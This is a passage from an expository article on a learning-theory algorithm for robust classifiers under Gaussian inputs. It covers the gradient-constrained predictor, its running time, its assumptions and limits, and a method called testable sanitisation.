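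To see what this achieves, take any point $z$ within $r$ of $x$ and follow the straight line from $(x,r)$ to $(z,0)$. Along it, the input moves at most $r$ while $a$ falls by exactly $r$. Whatever $Q$ gains from the movement of the input, it loses at least as much from the fall in $a$, so it cannot end higher than it started. The same reasoning from $(x,-r)$ gives a lower bound, so

$$Q(x,-r) \le Q(z,0) \le Q(x,r).$$

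Two evaluations at $x$ therefore bound the predictor throughout the ball.

The predictor can still be steep. For example, $Q(x,a) = h(x_1 + a)$ with the S-shaped function $h(t) = 1/(1+e^{-20t})$ meets the constraint, although it is not a polynomial. At $r = 0.1$, the interval between the two bounds is 0.76 wide for an input at $x_1 = 0$ but only 0.0003 wide at $x_1 = 0.5$. The algorithm limits the average width to a constant times $Kr$, so the predictor can rise steeply where few inputs are nearby.

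The algorithm works without any distances to the boundary in the training data. For every target classifier in the class, there is a function of $x$ and $a$ that moves the boundary outwards by $a$, or inwards if $a$ is negative. After smoothing, this function satisfies the constraint and a polynomial can approximate it closely, so the algorithm's search includes an accurate solution. The search is also convex, so every local minimum is global.

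The polynomial approximation can violate the gradient constraint slightly, so the algorithm permits a tiny average violation. It then averages the polynomial over Gaussian noise, which makes the bounds hold to within a small tolerance around all but a small share of inputs. Finally, it divides the input space into three parts and chooses a threshold for each. The resulting classifier has an error of at most $\mathrm{opt}_K$ plus a constant times $\varepsilon$, and a boundary volume of at most a constant times $Kr$. A single threshold might achieve a low error or a low boundary volume, but not both.

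### The running time and the assumptions

For $d$ input coordinates, the running time is about

$$d^{\,K^2/\varepsilon^2 + K^4r^2/\varepsilon^4},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent. When $Kr$ is no larger than about $\varepsilon$, the first term in the exponent dominates and the time is about $d^{K^2/\varepsilon^2}$. For fixed $K$, $r$ and $\varepsilon$ this is polynomial in $d$, but the power is enormous. With $K = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $r = 0.01$ it is about 100, so doubling the number of coordinates multiplies the time by $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. A polynomial of degree 100 in ten input coordinates and $a$ has about $5 \times 10^{14}$ coefficients. For the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 photograph, the number exceeds $10^{190}$.

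In the same range of $r$, the exponent matches, up to logarithmic factors, a known lower bound for a broad family of algorithms that learn from averages over the data, even when they don't have to produce a robust classifier. For Gaussian inputs, requiring robustness therefore need not make learning much slower.

The Gaussian assumption also limits practical use. The proof relies on how polynomials and noise behave under a Gaussian distribution, which photographs do not follow. Lange and colleagues extend the theorem to a wider family of bell-shaped distributions, but only if an unproved approximation result holds. With no assumption about the inputs, learning the same class can require exponentially many examples. The algorithm also needs a value for $K$ in advance, and its analysis assumes exact arithmetic with real numbers.

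The algorithm's guarantee may also be weak in absolute terms, because if every classifier with a small $K$ is inaccurate, $\mathrm{opt}_K$ is high and the algorithm may be inaccurate too. A larger $K$ allows more complicated targets but increases the permitted boundary volume and the running time. For the class of all convex regions, $K$ can grow in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, which is about 7 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the exponent in the running time would then be above 5,000.

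Lange and colleagues also describe a recent method called testable sanitisation, which starts from an existing classifier and works for any distribution of inputs. It either rejects the classifier or returns a similar one with a small boundary volume. The guaranteed radius is smaller than the original classifier's promised radius by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, or 55 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Without assumptions about the inputs, this loss is unavoidable up to logarithmic factors.
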